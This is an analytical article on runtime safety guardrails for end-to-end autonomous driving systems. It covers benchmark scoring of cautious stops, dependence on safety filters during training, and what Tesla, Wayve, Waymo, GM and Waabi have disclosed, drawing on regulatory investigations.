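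In March 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles, whose software it had already updated the previous November. According to its filing, the software sometimes reacted too cautiously and braked harder than necessary, and sometimes wrongly predicted a collision. The filing refers to the driving software in general, so it is unclear whether the main planner or the separate collision checker applied the brakes, though the effect on a motorcyclist behind the car is the same either way.

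Tesla's driver assistance drew many more complaints, but NHTSA closed that investigation in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), owners of Model 3 and Model Y cars made about 25,900 reports of sudden slowing with nothing ahead, typically by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The driver-assistance system, not the separate emergency brake, slowed the cars. NHTSA identified no collisions, though it did not rule out a defect.

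The two cases suggest that the number of needless interventions is a poor guide to harm, because harm also depends on how hard the car brakes and who is following it. Tesla's drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody in a driverless car can do. NHTSA found that complaints coincided with publicity about the problem, so they are also an unreliable measure of its frequency, and a developer needs logs from the cars.

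### How benchmark scores hide the benefit

Because the driving score multiplies route completion by infraction penalties, it can make a crash look better than a cautious stop. Suppose a vehicle blocks the road halfway along a route:

| What the car does | Driving score | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the vehicle, then finishes the route | 100 × 0.60 = 60 | No |
| Stops safely and stays there | 50 | No |
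| Stops safely, with a timeout penalty of 0.70 | 50 × 0.70 = 35 | No |
| Stops, then finds a way past | 100 | Yes |

A car that hits a pedestrian and drives on to the finish scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. Success rate doesn't distinguish them either, because both count as failures. If a guardrail turned every crash into a permanent stop, the success rate would not change.

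The same guardrail can therefore look very different on the two scores, as the neuro-symbolic guard did on Fail2Drive's altered routes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome, rather than as infractions with different weights. They also treat the small loss on familiar routes as a measure of needless intervention, because a guard that only adds restrictions can slow a good driver but not improve it.

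A guardrail's measured effect also depends on whether the scoring rules penalise slow driving. Wang and colleagues report that one planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 under rules with this penalty and 73.9 under rules that omit it and allow more time. Rules with the penalty treat caution too harshly in some situations, while the more lenient rules can hide the fact that a guardrail slows every trip.

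The planner SafeDrive shows how hard it is to trace a low score to caution. It had the best collision score of the eight planners on NAVSIM and ranked third there overall, but it ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for excessive caution. Something else probably contributed, because the closed-loop scores in that comparison leave out the penalty for slow driving, and two of the planners that moved ahead of SafeDrive in closed-loop driving had made less progress than it did on NAVSIM.

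Comparing each route's outcome with and without the guardrail is clearer than comparing averages. Engineers can count how many crashes became finished trips or stops, and how many finished trips became stops or crashes. A single average can hide the second group, where the guardrail made the outcome worse.

### Testing the pair again after every update

A test result applies only to the combination of policy and guardrail tested. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures are valid only for the model and domain tested, and that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model.

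Retraining a driving policy can make a guardrail's threshold outdated. Suppose a checker rejects any plan that passes within 1.1 m of a parked car, and the current policy usually leaves 1.5 m. A retrained policy that leaves 1.0 m may drive more smoothly through narrow streets, but it will trigger the guardrail at almost every parked car. Changing the guardrail causes a similar problem, because its interventions affect which situations the car gets into. Zhou and colleagues point out that a safety margin calibrated on whole drives with one filter must be recalibrated, or given a new mathematical bound, when the filter changes.

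An update can break the guardrail without changing its rules. Tesla traced its false emergency braking in 2021 to a communication fault between two chips that occurred when a car woke from a low-power mode. The fault made the vision networks run irregularly, so they produced false speeds for nearby vehicles. A test that always began with the computer fully running would have missed the fault.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend versioning the specifications that connect a system's parts and updating them whenever the model, its training data or its area of operation changes. They also recommend using test results to set the runtime monitor's thresholds. A developer could rerun replay and simulation tests for every release, and run a new guardrail alongside the old one, without letting it intervene,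 before switching over.

#### Policies that lean on the guardrail

If the guardrail is active during reinforcement learning, the policy may never experience the consequences of its own dangerous actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight path within limits on its position and speed. A filter replaced unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. During training, the researchers deducted a penalty from the reward for each correction:

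$$r'=r-\alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{corrected}}\rVert^2$$

Here $r$ measures how closely the drone follows the path, $u$ is a command and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives the average total of $r$ over a flight, out of a maximum of 250:

| Training | Flown with the filter | Flown without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
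| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy flew well with the filter on but failed almost completely without it. A larger penalty removed most of this dependence with little loss in performance, although even those policies broke the safety limits without the filter. One reason to train with the filter anyway is that a policy that had never flown with it did about 10% worse once the researchers added it (first row).

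A policy's dependence on its filter can be acceptable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter does not reduce eventual performance if the filter prevents every violation, restricts the policy as little as possible and stays the same after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also describes keeping the same filter as critical, because the policy learns to work with it.

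Real guardrails do not prevent every violation. Suppose a checker misses 1% of dangerous proposals. If the policy makes 100 such proposals over some distance, one gets through. If a retrained policy relies on the checker and makes 1,000 over the same distance, ten get through, even though the checker's miss rate is unchanged. Developers can detect the increase in dangerous proposals by running each new policy in simulation with the guardrail switched off and counting them.

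### Evidence a reviewer should request

- Outcomes for the same policy on the same routes with and without the guardrail, with crashes, stops and finished trips counted separately.
- The missed-hazard rate for each type of injected fault, including faults in the guardrail's own sensors and computer.
- Needless interventions per hour of silent running, with the total hours, the road and weather conditions, and the rule reviewers used to judge each alarm.
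- The time left to act on the car's real hardware, including the slowest cases as well as the average.
- Every crash, injury and near miss that followed an intervention, including those involving vehicles behind the car.
- Added travel time, unfinished trips and the places where the car stopped.
- The number of dangerous proposals each policy version makes with the guardrail switched off.
- The exact versions of the policy, guardrail and thresholds in every test, with repeat results for the release under review.

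## Judging what Tesla has disclosed about its guardrails

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has used a single end-to-end policy for city streets since version 12, released in early 2024. None of the Tesla statements discussed below describes a second driving stack beside the policy, like the one NVIDIA has described, or a checker that judges the network's planned path. The evidence suggests that automatic emergency braking keeps working while FSD drives, but not that it detects obstacles independently of FSD.

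Tesla's submissions to regulators are the strongest evidence about its guardrails, because officials can demand the underlying data. Talks by executives are first-hand but simplified. Release notes and manuals apply to the cars that customers own, but give little detail. A patent shows only that a company thought of a design. Outside inspection of the software could in principle reveal more than any of these, but an inspector who found a guardrail module would also have to show that it changes the network's commands in a known software version, since leftover code may do nothing.

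### The European submission

Tesla's *Article 39* is a dashboard of evidence supporting its application for European approval of FSD at Level 2. Tesla describes a network that learns from human driving and chooses its trajectory by "continuous probabilistic optimization". It says this approach is incompatible with rules-based regulations. That argument is about the regulations and does not rule out a guardrail, because a probabilistic planner can have fixed limits after it, as openpilot's does.

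Tesla attributes FSD's safety to driver monitoring, "context-aware system limits", driver education and warnings. Only the system limits sound like a guardrail, and Tesla does not explain what they are in that statement. It argues that FSD can be safe without performing flawlessly because a human oversees the system. In this account, the driver is the main check on the system and its main fallback.

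An automatic fallback also slows the car to a complete stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings. But the driver's inattention triggers this stop, so it would not prevent FSD from running a red light while the driver was watching the road.

According to Tesla's figures, cars using FSD on North American roads other than highways reached at least 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration about 365 times per 1,000 miles. FSD therefore cannot have had a strict cap below 3 m/s², such as the 2.5 m/s² implied by comma.ai's steering calculation, though it may have a higher one.

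The detected speed limit doesn't strictly cap FSD's speed either. Tesla asked for an exemption that would let FSD exceed the limit to match surrounding traffic, and analysed 708 European samples in which FSD had done so. Tesla refers to FSD adjusting a "maximum speed", so there may be a cap that changes with traffic.

Tesla also reports more than 230,000 tests of individual situations, such as roundabouts and crosswalks, on fixed routes in six European cities. FSD passed a test if the safety driver did not need to intervene, and it passed more than 99% of the tests. These results cannot show whether the network proposed a safe plan or another component corrected a bad one.

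### What the emergency braking figures measure

Tesla compares how often emergency braking activates with FSD and with a human driving a Tesla that has the same feature. These are its North American figures for January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Activations per million miles, human driving | Activations per million miles, FSD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 118.6 | 30.9 | 73% |
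| Arterial | 176.0 | 34.4 | 80% |
| Urban collector | 231.2 | 44.1 | 81% |
| Local access | 343.8 | 55.9 | 84% |

Tesla treats activations of automatic braking as a proxy for near misses, since it should brake only when a crash is imminent. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. People may use FSD where driving is easier.

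#### Whether the brake stays active

The raw count is more useful than the reduction for judging guardrails. Tesla recorded 67,434 emergency braking activations over 1.9 billion miles with FSD, or about one every 28,000 miles. If FSD switched emergency braking off, the count should be close to zero.

Some activations may have happened just after a driver took over. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the previous five seconds, and it may count braking in a similar way. The European data make it less likely that takeovers explain every activation, because Tesla's engineers there had instructions to intervene as little as possible and the brake still activated 69 times in just under a million miles.

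So emergency braking very probably remains active and can slow the car when the policy has not slowed it enough. It would be a guardrail if it runs outside the policy. Tesla's figures do not show that it does, because one network could produce both the driving commands and the signal that triggers the brake.

#### Whether the brake is independent

In the 2021 recall, a fault that made Tesla's vision networks run irregularly also caused false emergency braking, so emergency braking relied on those networks before version 12. If it still shares perception with the driving policy, both could miss the same obstacle.

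A low activation rate cannot rule this out. Let $\lambda$ be the number of imminent crashes per million miles and $m$ the share that the brake misses. Ignoring false alarms, the activation rate is

$$r=\lambda(1-m)$$

Suppose there are 100 imminent crashes per million miles. A brake that misses 10% of them activates 90 times, while one that misses 70% activates 30 times. The second brake is much worse, but it looks better on Tesla's measure.

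Missed hazards are unlikely to explain the whole reduction in activations, because Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer collisions severe enough to deploy airbags or similar restraints. But activations fell by more than collisions did. On highways, dividing Tesla's activation counts by all its recorded collisions gives 113 activations per collision for human driving and 60 for FSD. On local roads, the figures are 91 and 27.

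We would expect this if the brake caught a smaller share of dangerous situations under FSD than under human drivers. A more innocent explanation is that many collisions probably involve another driver hitting the Tesla, which FSD and its brake often cannot prevent. As FSD reduces other kinds of collisions, these make up a larger share of the total. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know whether and when the brake activated in each FSD collision.

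The European comparison is weaker. On local roads, the brake activated 37 times in about 54,000 miles with FSD, or 683 times per million miles, compared with 654 for human drivers. With so few events, the true FSD rate could plausibly be between 481 and 941. Tesla reports reductions of 77% to 97% on other European roads, but its own counts for urban collector roads give 74%. Tesla also compares trained engineers using FSD with ordinary customers driving themselves.

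### What Tesla's AI chief has said

Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, argues that engineers cannot write down what people want from a driver. For example, a driver braking for an obstacle has to weigh the discomfort of braking late against the time lost by braking early, and the right moment changes with speed and circumstances.

The main example is a puddle on a two-way road, which the car can drive through or avoid by swinging into the oncoming lane. One rule might forbid entering that lane and another might discourage driving through puddles, but the right choice depends on whether anyone is coming and how far the car can see. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network can learn to make them from human driving.

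This is a good argument against writing the whole planner as rules, but a much weaker one against a guardrail. The checker only has to determine whether an oncoming vehicle could arrive before the car returns to its lane, not whether avoiding the puddle is worth a detour. If it cannot determine this, it can reject the detour, and the car slows down and drives through the puddle.

Elluswamy's other objection applies more directly to checkers. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, February 2026) describes the interfaces between driving modules as "leaky abstractions" that lose some details and uncertainty. A checker that reads a simplified scene description has the same problem. It might block a detour that the network correctly judged safe using details the description left out.

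Both talks also include a case where the network did better than a simple rule would have. A car ahead began to spin, and FSD braked before that car hit a barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's path. The requested braking was about 4 m/s², according to the October talk. A checker that assumed the other car would keep its speed and direction would have predicted that it was moving away. But a guardrail that can only add caution would not have interfered with the braking, so the example isn't evidence against having one.

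#### Debugging or checking

Elluswamy says the network can explain its decisions in words and can output much of what a checker would need, including occupied space, vehicles, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries. The neuro-symbolic guard on TransFuser v6 relied on similar outputs.

The October talk leaves some doubt about how Tesla uses them. Elluswamy said they provide "some guarantees around the safety of the entire system", but he also said that only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is "auxiliary". The February talk explains more clearly that Tesla can attach this reasoning during training and detach it when the network drives, keeping it only for debugging.

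In a later talk in June, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy again described the outputs as a way to trace a wrong action back to what the network had misinterpreted. For instance, if the car tried to drive into a closed road, engineers could check whether the network had recognised the closure.

The readable outputs could still have one use on the road. Elluswamy said in October that the network could reason for longer in difficult situations before it acts. This might improve the action it proposes, but it would not let another component reject that action. Elluswamy does not describe a readable output blocking a command in any of the three talks, so the talks are much stronger evidence that these outputs are used for debugging than for checking commands while driving.

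Tesla may still use hand-written safety rules in training. In February, an audience member asked whether the simulator penalises collisions. Elluswamy said that it does, and that either a model or "explicit collision checks" could detect them. Such a penalty would teach the network to avoid collisions without a collision rule running in the car.

#### Two copies that check each other

The June talk describes one check that runs in the car. Tesla's computer has two main chips with redundant power supplies and sensor inputs. Each chip runs a copy of the neural networks, and the copies "sort of cross check each other". If one chip fails, the other can drive.

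Running identical networks on two chips and comparing their outputs protects against hardware faults. If a damaged chip outputs a sharp left turn while the healthy one continues straight, the comparison can detect the difference. But two identical networks that receive the same images will normally make the same mistake, so the second copy would catch almost none of the first one's perception errors.

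Elluswamy did not explain what the car does when the chips' outputs differ. He also mentioned using both chips together for "higher levels of intelligence", so they may not always do identical work. Comparing their outputs might then reveal network errors as well as hardware faults, but only if Tesla trained the networks differently enough for them to make different errors.

### Release notes, manuals and second-hand claims

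The version 12 release notes don't establish that no hand-written rules remain, though they are often cited as evidence of this. 42how's *End-to-End* reports that the new network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code in the software for city streets. That figure covers the code Tesla removed, so it doesn't show how much code remained or what the remaining code does. Emergency braking and driver monitoring could both have stayed outside the network.

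Tesla's manual, as quoted in the company's European submission, warns drivers that rain, fog, direct sun and other causes of low visibility "can significantly degrade performance". The warning does not specify whether the software restricts the network in those conditions.

Many web pages assert that hard-coded rules override FSD's network. Tesla's statements above support this only indirectly, and only for emergency braking. Such claims can be unreliable. For example, two pages on one site give accounts that are hard to reconcile. *Tesla FSD Perception* (kvynlim, 2026) describes a "thick substrate" of conventional software beneath the network, including rule-based systems. *Tesla FSD Production Deployment* (2026), from the same site, says the remaining code is 2,000 to 3,000 lines that only activate and manage the network. Neither account should count as evidence of a guardrail without a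 traceable source.

Understanding AI more cautiously suggests that Tesla may play down how modular its system is because investors like the idea of a single network. That is plausible, but a modular network need not contain a guardrail, because its modules could all help produce the plan even if none can reject it.

An outside inspection could test directly whether anything overrides the network by recording the network's acceleration command and the command that reaches the brakes at the same moment. If the network outputs a command to accelerate and the car brakes without driver input, another component has overridden it. Repeating the test on a closed track with one camera covered would help show whether that component depends on the same camera.

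### What the US investigations reveal

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has several open investigations into Tesla's automated driving. They provide evidence about how the cars behaved, and NHTSA has also requested some information about the design.

| Subject | Vehicles | Official steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | About 3.2 million | Investigation opened October 2024, upgraded March 2026; information request July 2026 |
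| Red lights and wrong-way driving | About 2.88 million | Preliminary evaluation opened October 2025; information request December 2025 |
| Certification of the Cybercab | About 1,000 | Audit query opened September 2026 |
| Speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition review opened October 2026 |

#### Low visibility

When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in 2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. This system is the closest thing to a documented runtime monitor in FSD, and NHTSA (2026) is examining whether it alerts drivers early enough.

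NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that in several of these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the investigation is now at the engineering analysis stage, which typically comes before a recall.

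The crashes suggest a common-cause failure, in which glare or fog blinds the network and the monitor also fails to recognise the problem. Emergency braking, if it activated, did not prevent them. But the monitor could be a separate program or another output of the driving network, and the published crash summaries do not show which.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla whether each crashed car had a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The name suggests a safety mechanism, but the request does not explain what it ranks, which might be trajectories, camera problems or something else. The request therefore does not prove that Tesla uses a trajectory checker. NHTSA also asks what FSD does before it hands control back, including any braking or steering. Tesla's answer could show whether the monitor can restrict the network or only warn the driver.

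#### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports alleging that FSD ran red lights, entered opposing lanes or went straight from turn-only lanes. NHTSA noted that some lane changes into opposing traffic appeared to give the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. The investigation's current stage is unclear, though Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the cars as under investigation in September 2026.

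A red-light veto with accurate information should have stopped the car at the line. If the allegations are correct, FSD either had no such veto, misread the light, or had a veto that failed, and outsiders cannot tell which. As with the complaints about sudden braking, the number of reports does not give a failure rate.

The Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* reproduces NHTSA's account of several incidents at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. In at least some of the red-light crashes NHTSA identified, FSD appeared to stop completely and then drive on against the light. It may have responded to a signal for another lane, but that is a guess. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at Joppa. Tesla could have done this by retraining the network, correcting a map or adding a rule for that junction.

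NHTSA has asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including how FSD classified the signal and what movement it planned. If FSD classified the light for its own lane as red and planned to cross anyway, that would be strong evidence that no effective veto was in place. If it classified the light as green, the crash would be little evidence either way, because a checker using the same classification would have allowed the plan.

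#### School zones and the Cybercab

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which drive without human supervision. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the file lists no crashes. NHTSA opened the review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so the allegation is not an NHTSA finding.

A school-zone limit is harder to enforce than an ordinary one, because it may apply only at certain hours or when lights flash. If the videos show what the petitioner alleges, the robotaxi did not enforce the limit on those occasions. It may have had no speed veto, used the wrong limit, or been designed to allow some speeding, which Tesla requested in Europe.

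The Cybercab makes these questions more pressing because it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified that the car meets federal vehicle standards, and whether it treated some of them as inapplicable. The certification does not show how the software checks the network's plans.

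Tesla has argued in Europe that a human makes up for the system's imperfections. That argument cannot apply to the Cybercab, whose passengers cannot steer or brake. The car therefore needs either an automatic checker and fallback or a network reliable enough to drive without them. We cannot tell from the Cybercab's deployment which Tesla has chosen, or whether its robotaxis have guardrails that customers' cars lack.

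#### Fatal crashes and redacted reports

In customers' cars, the driver can overrule the network. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports one such case from July 2026. This case does not show that any software can also overrule the network.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe federal records in which redactions leave important questions unanswered. A report that "Autopilot or FSD" was engaged may not concern the end-to-end network, since Autopilot is a separate and more limited system. Engagement alone also doesn't show what the network proposed, whether emergency braking activated or whether the driver intervened. To judge a guardrail from these reports, an outsider would need the software version and a record of the network's requests, emergency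 braking activations and driver inputs in the last few seconds before the crash.

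## Judging what Wayve, Waymo and other developers have disclosed

Developers' guardrails can be compared by asking what they check, what does the checking, which sensors they use, what the car does after a rejection, and what public evidence there is that they work. Waymo has described what its guardrail checks and what kind of system does the checking, but little else. Wayve has argued against adding hard constraints to a learned driver, and none of its statements discussed below describes a runtime checker.

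### Wayve

Wayve, a London company, supplies driving software to carmakers. In Arm's podcast *The Future of Autonomous Driving*, Wayve's Silvius Rus explains that one network takes in camera images and an ordinary road map and outputs a trajectory, which a controller then follows. A checker could therefore examine the trajectory before the car acts on it. Passengers in Wayve's London cars can already see the planned path on a screen, according to Wayve (2026). But Rus doesn't mention any component between the network and the controller that could reject a trajectory.

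#### The case for learned driving

Rus objects that every hand-written rule needs exceptions, and every exception needs another rule, until the system becomes "a house of cards". Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) that a car keeps encountering situations it has never seen before, and that he knows of no technology that handles them better than deep learning.

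This is a good reason to use a learned planner, but a checker can easily handle some unfamiliar situations that are hard for a planner. One of Ingenia's examples is a fake wall that a YouTuber set up across a road. At a similar wall in Fail2Drive, the strongest learned models failed, but the neuro-symbolic guard's radar check stopped the car.

Kendall also criticised guardrails more directly in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a Sequoia Capital interview from autumn 2025, disagreeing with people who want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees". Kendall argued that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity.

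*AutoAgent0*'s comparison offers some evidence for this view, because the car completed fewer routes with each of the six alternative guardrails than with the policy alone. But the objection applies much more to a complete second stack, like NVIDIA's, than to a small checker. A lidar check that brakes for solid objects doesn't need its own way of merging or choosing lanes, so it takes less work to maintain and can conflict with the policy in fewer ways.

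Kendall does not think more data is enough, either. In the same interview, Kendall says the architecture needs to be learned end to end but also "functionally safe", with a robust safety case for its behavior. That architecture could include a runtime checker, though Kendall doesn't mention one.

#### The human checker

Wayve and Uber began offering rides in London on 3 September 2026, for now with a licensed driver behind the wheel to supervise the system. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the trial covers up to 15 cars and lasts a year.

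Rus describes how this kind of supervision worked on an earlier drive of about an hour and a half from London to Cambridge. The car hesitated over a motorway lane change while another vehicle approached fast from behind, and the safety operator took over. Wayve then used the takeover as training data. (The car also chose the wrong lane at a roundabout, and Wayve's remedy was to give the network lane information it had been ignoring.)

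Rus thinks the car may have been about to do the right thing, so the takeover could have been unnecessary. A count of takeovers would not show this. Wayve would respond by retraining, which may help the next car that meets a similar gap, while a guardrail developer would need a checker that stops the current car from taking a gap that is too small.

Wayve has said a little about what its cars would do without an attentive driver. Rus expects cars that let the driver look away to need more redundant hardware, and to pull over if the driver cannot take back control. An old Wayve job advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Safety* sought someone to help design and implement minimum risk manoeuvres. These are signs of a fallback, but a guardrail also needs something to trigger the fallback when the policy proposes a dangerous plan, and the trigger in Rus's example is an unresponsive driver.

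#### The safety case

In a more recent job advertisement, Wayve seeks an engineer to design the safety cases for its first robotaxi and driver-assistance products. The engineer would work independently of the engineering and product teams and challenge weak evidence. The advertisement lists "engineering controls" among the things the safety cases must cover, which could include a runtime checker. This is good evidence that Wayve wants outsiders to be able to scrutinise its safety argument, but the advertisement doesn't include the argument itself.

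*Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes Wayve's work with the university on a standard way to test the datasets behind self-driving systems. Better datasets may produce a better policy, but the framework is not a guardrail because it does not check the policy's proposed actions on the road.

Outside evidence is limited. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a morning ride near Stuttgart by an engineer with two decades of experience in the field. The car slowed early for an oncoming van in a narrow street and yielded smoothly to a family at a crossing. The ride did not include heavy rain, snow or low sun, which are hard for a system that relies mainly on cameras. Dickmann also wanted to know how anyone would build a safety case for an opaque model, but ran out of time to discuss it with Wayve.

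#### Guardrails from Wayve's partners

Because Wayve sells software, the guardrail in a car that runs it may come from the carmaker or the chip supplier. Nissan plans to launch a Level 2 system in Japan in its 2027 financial year that uses Wayve's software. The prototypes have 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar. According to Nissan's *Next-generation ProPILOT*, Wayve's software processes the camera images, while the lidar is part of Nissan's own "Ground Truth Perception".

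Nissan (2025) presents this lidar system as a way of ensuring safety. In *Inside Nissan's next-gen AI self-driving tech*, Nissan's Tetsuya Iijima said on a test ride with Barretto that the reason is that shadows can confuse a camera-based AI, but not radar or lidar. This is also the usual argument for giving a checker its own sensors.

But Nissan has not explained whether the lidar can make the car brake when Wayve's network would not. The lidar might feed a separate checker that can brake the car, which could catch an obstacle the network missed. Or it might be one more input to the network, since Kendall says Wayve trains on data from cars with and without lidar, and the network could learn to make little use of it. Nissan could settle the question by removing an obstacle from the camera images on a test track, leaving it visible to the lidar, and reporting whether the car stops.

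Qualcomm's arrangement with Wayve is similarly unclear, because Qualcomm has not said whether its Active Safety software can override Wayve's trajectory. Qualcomm (2026) announced in March that carmakers could buy Wayve's software already integrated with Active Safety and Qualcomm's chips. Kendall welcomed the chance to deploy Wayve's network "alongside Qualcomm's Active Safety stack", only months after criticising hybrids. The two positions are compatible if Active Safety provides standard functions such as emergency braking. The "real-time monitoring" Qualcomm advertises may cover only hardware faults.

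Mercedes-Benz will also put Wayve's software in production cars within two years, as driver assistance, according to Popa (2026), *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*. Mercedes already sells the CLA with NVIDIA's software, which runs a classical stack beside the policy. If its Wayve cars have a different guardrail or none, Mercedes's safety record will cover two quite different designs.

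### Waymo

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, so the software has to catch its own mistakes. In August 2026, Waymo described an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo considers this layer essential for expanding Level 4 service safely, because people cannot easily understand how a purely end-to-end network reaches its decisions.

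This is a clear description of a guardrail, and it comes from a company whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, which makes it harder to judge what "hard" and "independent" mean.

#### Hard limits on uncertain estimates

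A checker can apply a limit exactly and still approve a dangerous plan, because it applies the limit to an estimate of the road. Let $m(\tau,s)$ be the margin by which trajectory $\tau$ meets a limit in the true scene $s$, and let $\hat s$ be the checker's estimate of that scene. The checker misses a hazard when

$$m(\tau,s)<0\le m(\tau,\hat s)$$

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/12 = 18.75 m to stop, ignoring any delay. If an obstacle is 18 m away but the checker estimates 20 m, the plan passes with 1.25 m to spare. The car then hits the obstacle at 3 m/s, even though the checker applied its rule in full.

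Only limits on the car's own motion can be hard in this sense, because they don't require a description of the scene. Red-light and collision rules require a scene description, and Waymo has not disclosed which parts of these checks are learned.

AI can be useful in a checker, for example to recognise when a police officer's hand signals override a red light, but the checker can then also allow such exceptions by mistake.

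If Waymo used reinforcement learning to teach the layer when to intervene, then training determined how the layer balances missed hazards against needless interventions. Engineers couldn't read that balance from a threshold in the code and would have to measure it. This would weaken the usual argument for a Simplex design, which is that the trusted part is simple enough to verify.

#### What "independent" could mean

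The layer could be independent of the driving system in its model, training data, sensors or computer. Waymo calls it separate but has not disclosed which of these differ.

Some of Waymo's other statements make shared weaknesses plausible. In the same August article, Waymo argues for using fewer, larger models and training smaller onboard models from them. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one Foundation Model that powers the company's wider AI system. If the driving system and the validation layer both learned from that model, both could fail to recognise the same unusual obstacle.

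If the errors of Waymo's driving system and validation layer were as closely correlated as those of the small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on the same images, the validation layer would catch only about 29% of the obstacles that the driving system missed. The real figure could be very different, because Waymo's networks are far larger and its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. Even a validation layer closely related to the driving system could reject a plan to pass too close to a pedestrian whom both had detected.

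Waymo has also not disclosed what happens after a rejection. The car might follow another candidate plan, brake in its lane or pull over, and these options have very different risks for a car without a driver. Waymo's 200 million miles of driving don't separate the layer's effect from the driving system's. Waymo could separate the two by publishing how often the layer rejects a plan and what share of those rejections its reviewers considered necessary.

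#### The Critic is a different system

Waymo also has an AI "Critic", which looks for bad driving in records of millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks for safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. Engineers use its findings to improve the driving system.

Waymo says its Critic analyses driving and feeds its findings back to developers, while its validation layer can block a plan before the car follows it. If a car cuts off a cyclist, the Critic can flag the manoeuvre so that Waymo can train its driving system to avoid it, but of the two, only the validation layer could have prevented the manoeuvre.

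The Critic's task is easier in one respect, because it reviews recordings and can use what happened after a manoeuvre. It could therefore help test the validation layer by finding dangerous manoeuvres that the layer approved. This would work best if the two systems missed different dangers, but Waymo has not disclosed how closely they are related.

### GM

GM has disclosed where its guardrails act but not how well they work. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a design in which shared encoders turn sensor data into internal features. One part of the network decodes these features into a readable list of moving objects and a map. Another part uses the features and the readable outputs to generate a trajectory. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

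Agarwal argues that guardrails make an ordinary end-to-end network safer but leave it hard to interpret and validate. That is true of the network, but engineers can validate the guardrails separately. GM's readable outputs should make it easier to find out why a plan was bad.

The decoded objects and map that GM's guardrails can use are a weaker basis for catching missed obstacles, because they come from the same encoders as the trajectory. GM also uses perception in training to penalise collisions and crossed boundaries, so hitting an obstacle that perception missed could go unpenalised.

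GM intends to derive all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from this one system. The driverless cars will need a complete fallback, which Agarwal does not describe. The article also covers what it calls 99% of everyday driving and leaves rarer situations, where guardrails matter most, to other research.

### Waabi and Motional

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, calls its end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable" in *Redefining safety* and says that it defaults to minimal-risk manoeuvres if a fault occurs. In its 2023 *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment*, the company commits to vehicles that can reach a minimal risk condition after any single independent fault or set of related faults.

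These commitments cover faults but not bad decisions, such as a plan to merge into a gap that is too short. Waabi does not describe a checker that would reject such a plan, and interpretability alone would not stop the truck from carrying it out.

Waabi has a promising way to test a guardrail. It adds simulated hazards to the inputs of a real truck as it drives, so engineers could measure the guardrail's delay and braking without putting anyone in front of the truck.

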